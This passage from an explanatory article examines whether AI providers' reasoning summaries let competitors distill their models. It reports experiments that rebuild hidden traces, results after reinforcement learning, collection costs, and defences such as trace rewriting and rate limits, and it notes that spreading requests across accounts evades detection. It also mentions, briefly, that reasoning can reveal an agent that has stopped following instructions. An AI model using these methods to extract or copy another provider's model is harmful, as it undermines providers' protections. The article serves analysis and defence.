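Llama scored 42.1% on MATH500 with no extra training. Training on the rebuilt traces raised its score to 52.4%, while training on the summaries and answers alone lowered it to 16.4%. The improvement from the rebuilt traces therefore accounts for only about 10 points of the 36-point difference between the two trained versions, and the other 26 points are damage from training on the summaries and answers.

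The damage may come more from changed habits than from lost knowledge. Llama normally writes out its reasoning, and training on GPT-5.4 mini's terse responses may have made it stop. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Qwen's score fell from 28.9% to 0.8% after training on the teacher's answers. Qwen is unlikely to have lost nearly all its programming ability, so it may have started writing its answers in a form the test couldn't score.

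The last two rows of the table isolate what the summaries added. On MATH500, they raised Llama's score by 5.2 points and Qwen's by 4.2. On JEEBench, the gains were 3.3 and 2.1 points. The largest gain is about 26 of MATH500's 500 problems, small enough that chance could explain part of it. But summaries also helped both students slightly on LiveCodeBench, so scores were higher with summaries in all six comparisons.

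The rest of the improvement came from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and the rebuilding model, and this share varied. Traces rebuilt without summaries account for 13.3 of the 15.4 points Qwen gained on JEEBench, whereas Llama's improvement on the same test depended entirely on the summaries.

Some of what the students learned may have come from R1 instead of GPT-5.4 mini, because the rebuilding model had learned from R1's traces. Llama did better on MATH500 when it trained directly on R1's traces, which are free to copy, than when it trained on traces rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini's output. R1 and GPT-5.4 mini score about the same on MATH500 (91.6% and 91.4%), so a competitor had little to gain by copying GPT-5.4 mini.

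A second version of the experiment is closer to the case that worries providers, in which the teacher is far ahead of any model the competitor has. In this version, the model that rebuilt the traces had learned from a much weaker reasoner. Qwen scored 28.3% on JEEBench with no extra training, 19.7% after training on the weak reasoner's own traces, and 31.6% after training on traces rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. The gain over no extra training was a modest 3.3 points, but GPT-5.4 mini's output contributed something the weak reasoner couldn't.

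Summaries also seem to help a competitor more when it is further behind. In the tests with R1 as the teacher, summaries added between 5.4 and 7.9 points on MATH500 and JEEBench when the rebuilding model had learned from the weak reasoner. When it had learned from R1 itself, their effect ranged from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 3.9, presumably because a model already trained on the teacher's reasoning depends less on summaries to rebuild it.

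The number of examples mattered too. Trained on 5,000 responses from GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen scored 67.0% on MATH500, which was lower than its score without the extra training. With 15,000 responses it reached 80.8%, still well below its teacher's score. Collecting 10,000 responses cost about $173, which any rival could afford.

### How both findings can be true

OpenAI's student models learned from summaries, apparently without anyone first rebuilding the missing steps. Zhang and colleagues also found that summaries without those steps make poor training text. Once another model has filled in the steps, the text has some of the original trace's value for training. Hiding the trace therefore makes copying harder and less effective, but a competitor can still learn something from what remains visible.

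How much a rival can learn from summaries may depend on the subject. OpenAI tested coding and security, and coding is where the rebuilt traces did worst. On LiveCodeBench, they left Qwen's score unchanged at 28.9%, while R1's real traces raised it to 33.2%. Llama's score fell with either. The researchers suspect that the rebuilt traces read too much like maths and didn't match the programming test's expected format.

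Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most studies underestimate the risk because they test student models before the reinforcement learning that developers usually add after distillation. The researchers rebuilt traces from summaries and answers and trained a small Llama model on them. At first it did worse than a model trained on the full traces, but after reinforcement learning there was essentially no gap on the harder maths problems.

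That can happen because a student needs only an occasional success for reinforcement learning to build on. Suppose a student solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and training on a rough reconstruction raises that to once in 50. With 64 attempts during reinforcement learning, the chance of at least one success rises from about 6% to about 73%. Training on the exact trace might have raised the success rate further, but reinforcement learning can make up much of the difference.

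Javaheri and colleagues got similar results with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. They also tested Gemini Flash 3.6, but had no full traces from it for comparison. Claude's summaries were the most concise of the three and GPT-5 mini's the most verbose, but both were detailed enough for the student to catch up.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, where exact traces kept their advantage after reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's reinforcement learning was light, and its students had learned from summaries instead of rebuilt traces. Javaheri and colleagues tested only maths, and their students had at most 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), far fewer than a serious competitor's model would have. Their main comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the answers. Exact traces could well give a temporary advantage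 to small models learning maths and a lasting one to larger models learning to write and secure software.

Outsiders have also extracted some hidden traces directly, as OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes, and providers have since tightened their protections.

### Detail for users and detail for rivals

A provider could respond by making summaries vaguer or removing them. Going by the figures for GPT-5.4 mini, removing them would have lowered the scores of a competitor's model by about 2 to 5 points on the maths and science tests, but users would have lost their only account of the reasoning. Leaving summaries off by default, as Anthropic does with its newest models, does even less to prevent copying, because a competitor can turn them on.

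Some details help a user much more than they help a competitor. In the boiler example, the homeowner needed to know that the 20% saving was a guess and that the model had assumed a ten-year stay. A summary could state both in a sentence or two, and training another model on them would do little to help it solve different problems.

Abandoned attempts may be another such case. Llama scored 62.0% on MATH500 after training on traces that Zhang and colleagues had rebuilt from R1's answers, and 59.6% after training on R1's real traces. They suggest that the real traces contained dead ends, while the rebuilt ones went straight to the answer. If so, a summary could include failed approaches, which developers want for debugging, without giving competitors much useful training text. The 2.4-point difference is only weak evidence for this.

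Researchers have also tried to write text that people can read but models can't easily learn from. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) investigates ways to rewrite a teacher's traces so that they are less useful for training. Javaheri and colleagues tested an older defence with the same aim, which alters the teacher's output as it is generated. Even the mildest setting made the teacher 10% worse at its task, and after reinforcement learning, a student trained on the altered text had almost caught up with one trained on unaltered text. Javaheri and colleagues didn't test the rewriting method, so it may work better.

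Limiting how many summaries one party can collect might harm users less, because someone checking an answer needs one summary, while a competitor needs thousands. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new protections cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. If the reduction lasts, providers could put more detail in each summary. It may not last, because a competitor can spread its requests over many accounts, and Javaheri and colleagues consider it hard to recognize such requests as related while they are still arriving.

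O'Shei objects to treating reasoning as a trade secret, since users pay for it and it often shows the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. A short, frank summary might be enough to reveal that problem, but a mathematician checking a long proof needs each step and the reason for it. A competitor training a model to write proofs needs the same steps, and the provider can't easily tell from a single request whether it comes from the mathematician or the competitor.
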